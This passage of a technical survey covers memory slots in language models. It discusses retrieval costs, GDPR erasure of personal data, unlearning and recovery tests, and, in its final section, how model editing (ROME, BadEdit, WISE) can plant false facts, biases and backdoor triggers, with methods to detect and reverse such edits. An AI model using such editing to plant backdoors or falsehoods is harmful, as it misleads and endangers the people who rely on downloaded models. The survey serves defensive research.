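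Ameur and colleagues list three problems that no storage design can fix: the model's weights may already contain the information, the same information may arrive in another message, and copies may have left the system before the deletion request. The first problem also affects ordinary datastores. In the Warbrick example, three quarters of the prediction came from a model that had trained on the same Wikipedia text, and deleting the entry did not change that part.

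### The price of keeping knowledge outside

Nearest-neighbour mixing needs a lot of storage because it saves a vector for each token. In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) turned 2.2 GB of text into a 44 GB datastore. A system that puts passages in the prompt needs only the text and a search index.

Using an external datastore is also slow. In tests from 2023, Min and colleagues' model produced about 1,830 tokens per second by itself, 420 when it read passages from a datastore of 1.2 billion tokens, and 32 when it mixed in neighbours from 410 million tokens. Their machine had slow disks, which exaggerates the gap, and searching less of the index was faster but less accurate. RETRO saves time by searching once per 64 tokens instead of once per token, and each search of its database took about 10 milliseconds.

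Retrieved passages take up space in the prompt, and the model has to process them every time, whereas a fact stored in a memory layer adds nothing to the prompt. Min and colleagues used one passage of 1,024 tokens. Running the model separately on ten passages and averaging the predictions lowered perplexity on news from 14.8 to 13.5, but took ten times as long.

Searches also miss text that is worded differently from the question, as Li found with personal facts. *MemCut* (2026) reports a similar weakness in agent memories for facts that depend on a chain of relations between people and firms. The systems answered 81% of questions about these facts, compared with 90% to 96% for other kinds. This also affects deletion, because a search for everything related to a request can miss text with different wording. After the systems had cleaned up, facts involving these chains were the easiest to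 recover in 12 of 16 set-ups.

### Recall and reasoning

Better next-word prediction doesn't always mean better answers. Geng and colleagues added datastores to three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Accuracy rose on most tests of recognising a text's topic or sentiment, often by less than a percentage point, but usually fell on questions that needed reasoning. Llama 2's score on GSM8K maths problems dropped from 14.8% to 12.1% with a datastore of mostly Wikipedia text, news and reviews.

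The researchers then ensured that the right answer was always among the neighbours. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 46.4% on NaturalQuestions, and from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two articles. Even with a perfect search, about half the answers were still wrong. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*, but the neighbours included only actors from the first show. Each neighbour adds probability to a next word, and no step combines information from two neighbours. A model that reads both articles in its prompt can combine them, so this result doesn't apply to that kind of retrieval.

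Lin and colleagues use a broader version of this argument to justify writing to slots. They doubt that retrieval suits reasoning and coding, where the right text to retrieve is hard to find. A programmer can look up a new function by name, but someone whose program crashes once in a thousand runs may need a lesson from an earlier bug that shares no words with this one, and a search may never find it. Geng and colleagues' results fit this view. Their datastore of 3,940 maths textbooks didn't improve GSM8K scores either, though they tested only nearest-neighbour mixing.

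Defenders of retrieval can reply that nobody has shown slots doing better. The experiments on sparse memory fine-tuning mostly taught facts, and the models described earlier often failed to reason with facts stored in rows or vectors. Those tests didn't measure whether slots can learn a skill, so the disagreement will remain until someone trains slots on a skill such as programming and compares the result with a model that can search the same material.

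Learning a skill would probably also make deletion harder, because training on thousands of programs would write to many of the same slots, and withdrawing one program would require a long replay. A company could divide its data as SILO does, training slots only on material it never expects to withdraw and keeping the rest in a datastore.

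## Can a person's data be erased by deleting slots?

Personal data is what a company is most likely to have to withdraw. Deleting slots can erase it if the slots hold only one person's data, as in a per-user table, and the company also deletes every copy. Deleting slots doesn't remove what the model learned about that person in its original training. In a table that holds many people's data, deletion can leave traces or damage other people's entries.

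### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. The organisation must act without undue delay and normally has a month to report what it has done.

The right to erasure applies only in cases listed in the law, mainly when an organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, the person has withdrawn the consent the organisation relied on, the person objects and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue, or the processing was unlawful. An organisation can still keep data that another law obliges it to keep, such as invoices, or that it needs for a legal claim. Other exceptions cover free expression, public health and some research.

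The regulation doesn't define erasure, but a case at the EU's Court of Justice concerns a similar question. According to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a former Catholic wanted the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its record of baptisms. The diocese crossed out his entry but left it legible, and the Belgian regulator then told it to erase the entry. In a non-binding opinion in October 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina said that if the man is entitled to erasure, the Church must obscure the details that identify him. It could keep the date and place of the baptism if nobody could identify him from them.

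### Do weights hold personal data?

Article 17 covers a model's weights only if they contain personal data, and European authorities have disagreed about whether they do. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that they don't, because a language model breaks names into fragments and stores only statistical relations between them. On this view, people can ask a company to erase what they typed into a chatbot or what the chatbot wrote about them, but they have no right to have anything erased from the weights.

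The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chances of extracting training data about a person and of getting such data through ordinary queries are both insignificant. Both assessments must consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use. The French authority, the CNIL, followed this approach in its 2025 guidance, which advises developers to test whether their models are anonymous by attacking them. The CNIL accepts that retraining a model for one request may be disproportionate and that filtering the model's output can sometimes be enough.

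Courts have considered a similar question in copyright cases. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics of nine German songs, because simple prompts made the models reproduce them. OpenAI had argued that its models reflect what they learned from the whole training set and don't store particular texts. The court held that memorised lyrics were copies even if they were only numbers spread across the weights. The same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the pictures. Neither ruling concerns data protection, but the Munich court's reasoning would be hard to reconcile with Hamburg's.

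The dispute matters less for slots that a company writes on purpose. A row trained to produce the name of a customer's doctor would almost certainly fail the Board's test, because it exists to let a query retrieve that name.

### The law in late 2026

The proposed changes to the GDPR had not been adopted by late November 2026. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus, whose amendment to the AI Act has taken effect. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the GDPR changes on 21 October 2026, and that talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own. On 24 November, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin described Parliament's position as still outstanding.

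The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the Council rejected this. Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting Parliament's position, also rejected it, as Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*.

According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which relays criticism from the campaign group noyb, the Council's text would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI. If a company relied on that interest instead of consent, people could no longer force erasure by withdrawing consent. They would have to object, and the company could argue that its reasons outweigh theirs.

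The Commission also assumes that weights can hold personal data. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Commission accepts in a recital that a model may retain sensitive data, such as health information. Under the proposed rule, a company that finds such data would have to remove it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, stop it from appearing in the output.

### Deleting the slots that an input reads

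Shah, Träuble and colleagues (2023), in *Low Compute Unlearning via Sparse Representations*, delete knowledge by finding the slots that it uses and blocking them. They tested this on models that classify images, not on language models. The model works in three steps:

1. A frozen, already trained image model turns a picture into a vector.
2. Fixed random matrices turn that vector into 256 short ones, and each of these searches its own table of 4,096 key-value pairs for the nearest keys. The tables hold about a million pairs altogether.
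3. The model averages the values it finds, and the average gives a score for each class, such as "car" or "cat".

Training changes only the values. To delete a class, the method runs that class's training pictures through the model, records which key-value pairs the model selects, and sets the distance to those pairs to infinity. The search then selects the next nearest keys, whose values contain little about the class.

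This table shows one experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes.

| Pairs blocked | Accuracy on the deleted class | Accuracy on the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 92.6% |
| 150,000 | 10% (chance) | 93.0% |
| 180,000 | 0% | 92.9% |

Removing one of ten classes required deleting about 17% of the table's slots and did not reduce accuracy on the other classes. The experiment closest to a privacy request used 400 training photographs of each of 100 celebrities. Accuracy on the deleted celebrity fell from 100% to zero, and accuracy on the rest changed by less than 0.2%.

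Deletion also took little computation because it needs no training. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it took 3 to 6 trillion operations, compared with about 5,600 trillion to retrain a comparable model's final layer without the class. On a set with 100 classes, however, accuracy on the remaining classes dropped noticeably after the researchers deleted more than six to eight.

The method doesn't work for removing a single example, as Shah and colleagues point out. If an engineer blocks the pairs that one photograph of a celebrity uses, the search moves to neighbouring keys trained on other photographs of her, so the model still recognises her. Similarly, a language model that learned a person's address from several documents may still produce it after an engineer blocks the pairs that one document uses.

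Blocking a key-value pair leaves its value in the file, where anyone who removes the block can use it again, so an engineer would also have to overwrite the value. The frozen image model may still keep information about the deleted class.

Blocking the 500 slots that one update changed in a language model's memory layer would also remove what those slots held from the original training, so restoring their old values is better if they were logged. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) proposes unlearning through discrete codes in language models, but its codes stand for concepts, and a person rarely has codes of their own.

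### One request from start to finish

Suppose Jonas uses an assistant that stores personal facts in per-user rows, as in Li's design. He has told it 100 facts, including his cardiologist's name. He closes his account and asks the company to erase everything.

| Place | What it holds about Jonas | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| His table | Rows trained on his 100 facts | Delete it, including copies on the servers |
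| Conversations and training prompts | The facts in plain text, with rewordings | Delete them |
| Notes and summaries the model wrote | Facts copied from the conversations | Trace and delete them |
| Write log | Row numbers, values and sources | Delete his entries |
| Backups | Earlier copies of all of these | Destroy their encryption key or let them expire |
| Adapter shared by all users | His facts, if the company trained it on them | Retrain it without them |
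| Invoices | His name and payments | Keep them for as long as tax law requires |
| Pretrained model | Anything in its training text | Test it, then filter the output if necessary |

The first step is the easy one, because the server never leaves Jonas's rows in the shared model.

Erasing a person's data requires deleting the row numbers as well as the values. Anyone with the table's hash functions can hash a guess such as "my cardiologist is" and check whether the resulting row numbers are in Jonas's list. Each phrase has about 16 row numbers, so a full match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The list could therefore reveal that he has a heart condition even if the rows are gone.

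Restoring a backup can also undo a deletion. If a server fails and the company restores last week's copy, Jonas's table comes back. To delete it again, the company needs a list of past deletions, which should identify him only by an account number.

If Jonas wants to erase only the cardiologist's name, the company can't simply remove 16 rows, because Li trains all of a user's facts together and the other rows may have adjusted to them. The clean solution is to train a new table on the remaining 99 facts, which the company can do only if it has kept them in plain text.

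Other people's tables may also mention him. If his wife has told the assistant "my husband's cardiologist is Dr. Weber", that fact is in her table. It is personal data about both of them, and the company has to weigh his request against her use of it.

The pretrained model is the last place to check. If Jonas once wrote a blog about his illness, the model may have learned about it before he opened an account, and deleting his slots won't remove that knowledge. The company can test for this by asking the model about him without his table loaded. If the model gives accurate private details, the company can filter them out of the answers, but the information stays in the weights. If the filter works by name, the company also has to keep a list of the people who asked to be forgotten.

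### When the log keeps the erased data

The old values that a write log keeps for rollback can contain the data that someone wants erased. Deleting that person's entry isn't enough if updates share slots. In the earlier example, update A changed a slot from 1 to 3, and update B then changed it to 6. B's log entry records the old value, 3, which is what A wrote. The entry for any later update to that slot could also hold part of A's change.

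Replaying the later updates without A also solves this problem, because the new log entries come from a table that never contained A. The company can then delete the old entries, but it has to keep everyone else's training data.

Encryption takes less work. The company could encrypt each logged value with the keys of every update that influenced it. Destroying A's key would make the 3 in B's entry unreadable, and also the 6 in the entry of any later update to that slot. The company could no longer roll back those later updates exactly. Ameur and colleagues tested keys of this kind on the notes of AI agents, but not on slots.

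A third option is to keep the full log for a short time, perhaps 30 days, and then keep only the parts needed for an audit. If those include a hash of the source text, someone could recover a short fact by hashing every likely doctor's name until one matched. Mixing a secret key into the hash, and destroying the key with the data, prevents this.

Replacing Jonas's name in the log with a code would not be enough while the company can still link the code to him. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that, under a Court of Justice ruling, the same data can be personal for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic way to identify the person. The Council's proposed Article 25a would write this into the GDPR. The change might help an outside auditor who receives only the coded log, but not the company that holds the list of codes.

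### Testing whether the data is gone

The simplest test is to try to extract the data. A tester asks about the erased fact directly, rewords the question, asks in other languages, and gives the model the opening words of the source document to continue. The tester then compares the results with those from a model that never saw the data. That model can sometimes guess right, so a model that has been made to forget can stand out if it never does.

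Shah and colleagues checked for this second problem. They trained a model on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, then deleted one of the nine until the model's errors on it resembled its errors on the class it had never seen. A simple classifier distinguished the two with 53.5% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. After deletion by a rival method that needs extra training, the classifier's accuracy was 51.5%.

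Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, build the comparison into their score. If $F$ measures how well the model reproduces the deleted data and $F_0$ is the same measure for a model never trained on it, then

$$\text{forget degree} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{F}{F_0} - 1\right|\right).$$

If the reference model scores 0.4, models that score 0.5 and 0.3 both get a forget degree of 0.75, because forgetting too little and forgetting too much count equally.

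Passing an extraction test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, so Xu and colleagues also try to bring it back. In relearning, they train the model a little more on data that doesn't include the deleted facts and check whether those facts return. They also round the weights to four bits each, as people often do to run a model on a smaller computer. For example, if a weight was 0.52 when the model knew a fact and unlearning moved it to 0.56, rounding to multiples of 0.125 turns both numbers into 0.5, which undoes that part of the unlearning.

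The researchers argue that changing too few weights leaves a model open to this kind of recovery. Knowledge from ordinary training spreads through a model, so an edit confined to a small region can block the usual route to a fact but leave other traces of it in place. Their method changes the quarter of the layers that matter most to each request. After 300 successive deletion requests, an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model had a forget degree of 0.73, compared with 0.64 and 0.60 for the two best competing methods. Training the model to get the deleted text wrong had ruined it by the first check, after 60 requests.

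The new method also had the highest forget degree after four-bit rounding and after relearning on a mixture of data. But the methods differ in much more than the number of weights they change, so the comparison doesn't show that sparsity caused the weaker results. One very localised method, PISCES, damaged the model so badly that its score can't be used to judge recovery. The researchers also taught the model the invented facts by fine-tuning shortly before deleting them, and facts learned in pretraining may behave differently.

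The risk that a deleted fact can be recovered depends on whether the deletion covers every slot the original update changed. If an update changed 500 slots and nothing else, restoring all 500 is enough, provided no later update built on them. A tester can check this without attacking the model by comparing a hash of the restored table with one from before the update. If the hashes match, the tables are identical, and no relearning or rounding could recover the fact from one but not the other. Blocking only 25 of the 500 slots might stop the model from giving the answer but leave most of the change in place. Nobody has a list of the places where pretraining stored a fact, so only attacks can test whether such a fact has been deleted.

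### Memories that expire

Some user data could disappear without a request. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, store facts about a user in weights and give each storage location its own rate of decay. They attach a LoRA adapter to a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model and treat the 32 columns of one of its matrices as slots. Each kind of fact goes to a pair of columns, which gives 496 possible addresses. After $\Delta t$ days without a write, column $i$ becomes

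$$B_i \leftarrow B_i\, e^{-\Delta t/\tau_i}.$$

A small network determines whether to store each new fact, how many training steps to spend on it, and which of five values of $\tau$ to use. With $\tau = 25$, a column keeps 37% of its strength after 25 days and 2% after 100. With $\tau = 20{,}000$, it keeps 95% after three years. A second adapter learns to answer "Unknown" when the stored trace is weak.

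The researchers tested the system on simulated histories of 15 users, with questions about facts that were still valid and facts that had expired. The score is accuracy averaged over five kinds of fact.

| System | Overall | Short-lived facts |
|---|---|---|
| Best continual-learning method | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Fading columns | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Text search with a similar computing budget | 0.50 | 0.68 |
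| The same, with a trained manager | 0.55 | 0.77 |

The continual-learning method never output "Unknown" for an expired fact, because it was designed to keep everything. Fading columns did much better, but searching stored text was still more accurate on short-lived facts, which are the ones that most need to expire.

Facts that share a column also share its rate of decay, because each write replaces the column's old $\tau$. A note about an illness, meant to fade within weeks, could last for decades if the user's profession were later written to the same column. Conversely, the system often lost long-term facts because short-term ones were later written to their columns.

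Fading a fact also doesn't erase it. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh count a fact as expired if the model answers "Unknown", but multiplying a column by 0.02 keeps its numbers in the same proportions. Anyone with the file, the value of $\tau$ and the date of the last write could multiply the column by 50 and get nearly the original back, unless later writes had changed it. Setting the column to zero would remove the data, but each column belongs to 31 of the 496 addresses, so this would damage other memories too. Giving long-lived facts their own columns would reduce that damage. In the researchers' tests, it also improved recall of those facts but doubled storage from 11 to 22 megabytes per user.

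## Can slots be used to plant false facts or backdoors, and can that be found?

Anyone who can write a true fact to a slot can write a false one in the same way, and tests of editors routinely do this. For example, Cai and colleagues wrote 2,000 false facts from CounterFact to a model's n-gram table with 99.5% success. Someone with a trusted copy of the table can easily find such changes. Finding them without a copy is much harder, because researchers developed the main detection and reversal methods on edits to ordinary weights.

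### Cheap edits to a model that others will download

The main worry is that someone could edit a public model and upload it again as an improved version for others to download. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a model advertised as better at summarising news. The improvement may be real, but the model may also contain edits that favour a political view. Sharing sites such as Hugging Face don't check whether an uploaded model was trained the way its publisher describes.

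Besides false facts, an attacker can plant a bias or weaken a model's safety training. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase, that makes an otherwise normal model do what the attacker wants. In Youssef and colleagues' example, a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications, and the model approves any that contain the trigger.

*BadEdit* (2024) showed that model editing could plant backdoors. Youssef and colleagues report that the method needed 15 examples and 120 seconds, and that the backdoors survived later fine-tuning. *BadEdit* tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion weights, so these figures may not hold for today's much larger models. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, planting a behaviour by editing generally takes orders of magnitude fewer examples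 than fine-tuning.

Youssef and colleagues also answer the objection that editing damages models so badly that nobody would use them. They accept that a single edit with ROME sometimes ruins a model, but say that later versions of the method avoid this. They also address the objection that most people use services such as ChatGPT, whose developers control the weights. They reply that journalists and organisations with confidential data often run downloaded models, and that a developer's own employees could edit a model.

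### What planted facts did to models

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, planted falsehoods, such as that vaccines contain microchips, in five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. After ROME edits to Llama 3, the model gave the false answer to 90% of direct questions about common-sense falsehoods, 70% of rewordings and 72% of questions that used another name, such as "immunizations" for vaccines. Falsehoods with specialised terms were harder to plant, and the corresponding rates were 52%, 47% and 29%. Across the five models, ROME's success on direct common-sense questions ranged from 45% to 90%.

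Chen and colleagues also planted biased sentences one at a time. After the edits, the share of matching questions to which Llama 3 gave the biased answer rose from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race. A single biased sentence also made models more biased on unrelated questions, which makes the attack more harmful but gives a tester more chances to notice it.

Two years later, *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test that combined several sets of false, biased and unsafe edits. The table shows its results for false facts in Llama 3. The last column gives the share of unrelated facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

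| Editor | Planted answer, before → after | Related questions, before → after | Unrelated facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 22% → 99% | 22% → 58% | 42% |
| MEMIT, which edits several layers | 22% → 72% | 22% → 39% | 37% |
| WISE | 22% → 100% | 22% → 99% | 100% |

WISE, which keeps edits in a side copy of one matrix, may be less useful to an attacker than its perfect score suggests. Yang and colleagues measured far lower scores for WISE when models wrote their own complete answers.

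Some planted facts also affected answers to multi-step questions, which depend on several facts. With WISE, Llama 3 answered 48% of these questions in line with the planted facts, up from 13%. With ROME, the share rose only from 16% to 21%.

Broad tests barely registered the edits. Mao and colleagues made five false edits to Llama 3 with ROME and ran four general tests.

| Test | Before | After |
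|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.2 | 61.1 |
| NaturalQuestions | 33.0 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| NLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 85.2 | 83.9 |

The maths score is suspiciously high for a model of this size, so the scoring may have been too lenient to show any damage. The other three scores fell by about one point each. In the fact-by-fact test above, ROME changed more than half of the unrelated answers. The two experiments used different numbers of edits, so they aren't directly comparable, but an average exam score is a weak test for tampering.

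Slot edits could be even harder to notice. Li's user tables raised the error on unrelated text by only 0.00005 bits per byte, and a table of false facts written the same way should raise it by about as much.

### Telling edited facts from learned ones

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a classifier that guesses whether a model's answer comes from its original training or a later edit. It uses the last layer's hidden vector at the end of the question and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. Edits with ROME leave a strong trace in both, because the edited model becomes unusually confident in its new answer. A simple classifier that combines many yes-or-no rules could detect these traces after training on a fairly small number of examples.

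Youssef and colleagues tested four editors on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. MEND and MALMEN, which use a separate trained network to calculate the weight changes, left much fainter traces than ROME. They report that MALMEN's edits remain hard to detect, especially when the test facts come from a different dataset from the training examples. Mao and colleagues trained a similar classifier, which detected ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL with high accuracy but generalised poorly to editors it had not seen, which matters because an attacker has no reason to reveal which editor they used.

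The classifier also needs a list of facts to check. The microchip answer turns up only if someone asks about vaccines, and a backdoor with an unknown trigger would not be on the list.

The researchers left out GRACE, SERAC and similar editors because a user can undo their edits by removing the added storage. Removing the storage works for a codebook attached to a finished model, although it also removes any useful corrections. It doesn't work for a table that was part of the model's training from the start, such as Engram's, because the model needs that table to answer factual questions.

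### Recovering the planted answer from the weights

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* starts from the weights, so a defender doesn't need a list of suspected facts. Its main tests use ROME, which changes one feed-forward matrix:

$$W_2' = W_2 + u v^\top.$$

The matrix $u v^\top$ has entry $u_i v_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. It has rank one, so its output depends only on the input's component along $v$ and always lies along $u$.

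The tracing method, EditScope, has three steps:

1. Make 600 practice edits with known answers, and keep the edited matrix from each.
2. Put each matrix into the model, feed the model five meaningless tokens, and train another part of it until it outputs the planted answer.
3. Put in the suspect matrix and read the answer.

For ROME edits, EditScope recovered the planted answer 99% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 98% in GPT-J, 96% in Llama 3 and 91% in Qwen2.5. Accuracy stayed above 85% for kinds of fact that the practice edits didn't cover. EditScope worked much less well for some other editors. For MEMIT edits, it recovered 91% of the answers in Qwen2.5 but 66% in Mistral. For AlphaEdit, which makes the planted answer less prominent in the weights, it recovered only 2% to 3%.

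The method gives the answer but not the question, so a reviewer might learn that someone had taught the model to say "Glasgow" without learning what about. A second classifier predicted which of 30 types the fact belonged to, such as a person's birthplace or a company's headquarters. It was right 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL and 27% for Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing.

The practice edits are a weakness in practice because each one changed a single fact in the original model, and anyone who has the original can find a tampered matrix by subtracting its weights from the suspect model's. A user who has only the suspect model would have to make the practice edits on that model, which the main experiments don't test.

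Another sign of tampering can be checked without practice edits or the original. Removing the strongest parts of a matrix, one after another, makes the model produce a greater variety of continuations for ordinary text if the matrix has been edited. GPT-J produced an average of 1.4 different continuations with an unedited matrix and 2.5 with an edited one. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 (1.4 versus 1.8).

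### Dropping the strongest components

The reversal method relies on singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W_2' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

In each piece, $b_i$ is a unit input direction, $a_i$ is a unit output direction and $\sigma_i$ is the strength. If an edit is much stronger than the knowledge already in the matrix, it should dominate the first few pieces, so the method drops the first $k$.

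Suppose the original matrix is diagonal, with 1, 2 and 3 on the diagonal, and an edit adds 10 to the first entry.

| Matrix | Diagonal | Output for input (1, 0, 0) | Output for input (0, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 3) |
| Edited | 11, 2, 3 | (11, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 3) |
| Strongest piece dropped | 0, 2, 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 3) |

The edit is gone and the second input is unaffected, but the original 1 is gone too, because it lay in the same direction as the edit. This may be one reason the method removes planted answers more reliably than it restores the old ones.

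A weaker edit is harder to remove. If it added only 0.5, the diagonal would be 1.5, 2 and 3, and the strongest piece would be the 3, which the edit didn't change. Dropping that piece would destroy old knowledge and leave the edit in place.

The results for real models follow the same pattern. The researchers tried dropping up to 15 pieces after single ROME edits and reported the best result for each model.

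| Model | Pieces dropped | Next word matches the original model | Next word is still the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

In GPT-2 XL, the strongest piece was almost identical to the edit, and dropping it alone restored 87% of the answers. In Llama 3, the edit was spread over several pieces, so dropping one restored only 5%. Reversing AlphaEdit's quieter edits required dropping 475 pieces in GPT-2 XL, which restored 81% of the answers, and 2,162 in Llama 3, which restored 64%.

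The best number of pieces was chosen by comparing the results with the original model, which a defender wouldn't have. For ROME the exact number matters little, because the scores level off after about ten pieces in most of the models. For AlphaEdit, a defender who guessed 15 would probably achieve very little.

### Removing only the harmful edits

Dropping the strongest pieces also removes useful edits. After 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, dropping them left only 21% of the model's answers about the other edited facts unchanged. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* describes a way to remove chosen edits and keep the rest. The method keeps the strongest pieces, but multiplies each number in their vectors by a gate between 0 and 1 and then rescales each vector to its original length.

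Suppose one piece has the input direction (0.8, 0.6), and a useful edit relies on the first number while a harmful one relies on the second. Gates of 0.5 and 0.1 turn the vector into (0.4, 0.06), and stretching it back to length 1 gives (0.99, 0.15). The response to the harmful edit falls from 0.6 to 0.15, while the response to the useful one rises from 0.8 to 0.99. Without the stretching, the response to the useful edit would have halved to 0.4.

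Training sets the gates to make the gated model's predictions for each harmful fact match those of a model with the strongest pieces dropped entirely. A penalty discourages changes at any token other than the last one in the subject's name.

The researchers made 100 edits to each model and then tried to reverse 50 of them. For comparison, they used AlphaEdit to edit the same 50 facts back. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of those 50 facts for which the next word matched the unedited model's. The second is the percentage of the other 50 for which it still matched the edited model's.

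| Model, editor and dataset | Gates | Editing back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, CounterFact | 96 / 74 | 85 / 85 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME, ZsRE | 97 / 77 | 99 / 47 |
| Llama 3, ROME, CounterFact | 76 / 84 | 76 / 91 |
| Llama 3, ROME, ZsRE | 73 / 87 | 61 / 86 |
| Llama 3, MEMIT, CounterFact | 59 / 55 | 59 / 77 |
| Llama 3, MEMIT, ZsRE | 47 / 49 | 38 / 47 |

Editing the facts back preserved more of the other edits in all three cases on CounterFact, but the gates did about as well or better on ZsRE. The first figure is inflated, because the edited GPT-2 XL already matched the unedited model on 21% of the chosen CounterFact facts. The test uses rewordings, and some of the edits had never worked on those.

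The attacker's exact wording is a harder test, since the defender doesn't know it. On rewordings, repair reduced the KL divergence between the Mistral model's predictions and the original model's from 2.2 to 0.1. On the attacker's wording, the divergence fell from 7.2 to 1.4, so part of the edit remained.

The method assumes that someone has already identified the harmful edits. Any mistakes in detection carry over into the repair, and the researchers did not test the two stages together.

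### What a trusted copy reveals

A defender with a trusted copy of the table only needs to compare it with the suspect table row by row to find every altered row, however rare its trigger. A list of row hashes from the developer is also enough to find the altered rows, but restoring them requires the old values.

Comparing a model with its original can reveal edits to ordinary weights too. Subtracting the original matrix from one that ROME has edited leaves $u v^\top$, from which a reviewer can recover $u$ and $v$. With slots, the reviewer can also find the texts that make the model read each altered row. In an n-gram table, the reviewer can hash likely phrases as well to see which ones map to those rows, which could expose the trigger.

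A planted fact can be hidden among legitimate updates. Suppose the publisher of the news model says that it trained on 1,000 articles, updating 500 rows for each. A comparison with the original model could list up to half a million changed rows, and a planted fact might account for 500 of them. Youssef and colleagues want sharing sites to verify that an uploaded model results from the training its publisher claims. With slots, this would take less work. A checker with the original model, the articles and the training settings could repeat the updates and compare the two tables, allowing for small rounding differences. Any row that differed by more would need another explanation. The check would not catch a falsehood in the articles themselves, and it depends on the publisher releasing them.

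Converting a table to a smaller number format also changes every row's hash, so the checker has to convert the trusted copy the same way first. A comparison only shows what changed since the trusted copy, so it would miss a row that an employee planted before the first release, because every official copy contains it.

### Looking for a planted row without one

A tester without a trusted copy may never ask the question that makes the model read a planted row. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, and a billion tokens of test text would cover less than 0.001% of them. Natural phrases are far more likely than random ones to appear in the test text, but an attacker can choose a phrase that almost nobody writes.

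Sparse memory fine-tuning is designed to write to memory-layer slots that ordinary text rarely reads, so a false fact or backdoor planted this way is less likely to change the results of ordinary tests.

A tester could inspect the rows directly instead. A computer can quickly list the words that each of a million rows favours, but reading the lists would take one person 16 years without a break, at the 8.5 minutes per value that Geva and colleagues' annotators needed. Software would have to pick out suspicious rows first, and it could miss some because trained rows often don't clearly favour the word they were trained to produce.

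The reversal methods probably don't carry over to slot tables. Both look for an edit among the strongest components of a matrix, and a write to one row is a very weak component. In a table of a million rows with 1,024 random numbers each, every component of the decomposition has a strength of about 31 times the length of a row, so replacing one row would barely affect the strongest components. Even changing 500 rows in the same direction, each by its full length, would add a component with a strength of only 22 row lengths. Dropping the strongest components would therefore erase general knowledge and leave the planted rows behind. Real tables aren't random, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

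All four editing methods in *Has this Fact been Edited?* change ordinary weights, as do those in the experiments on tracing, reversal and selective reversal. Mao and colleagues used WISE to plant facts, but when discussing detection they name only ROME, MEMIT and IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt. The classifiers might still work on slots, because they examine the model's answers and hidden vectors instead of its weights, but someone would have to ask about the right fact.

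For tables trained with the model from the start, preventing tampering looks more promising than detecting it. If the developer publishes a signed list of row hashes with the first release, every later user can check whether any rows have changed. Software could refuse to load a table whose changed rows lack a valid signature. Youssef and colleagues propose a similar protection for ordinary weights, in which the model stops working properly if someone edits it without a private key, but they expect it to be difficult to build.
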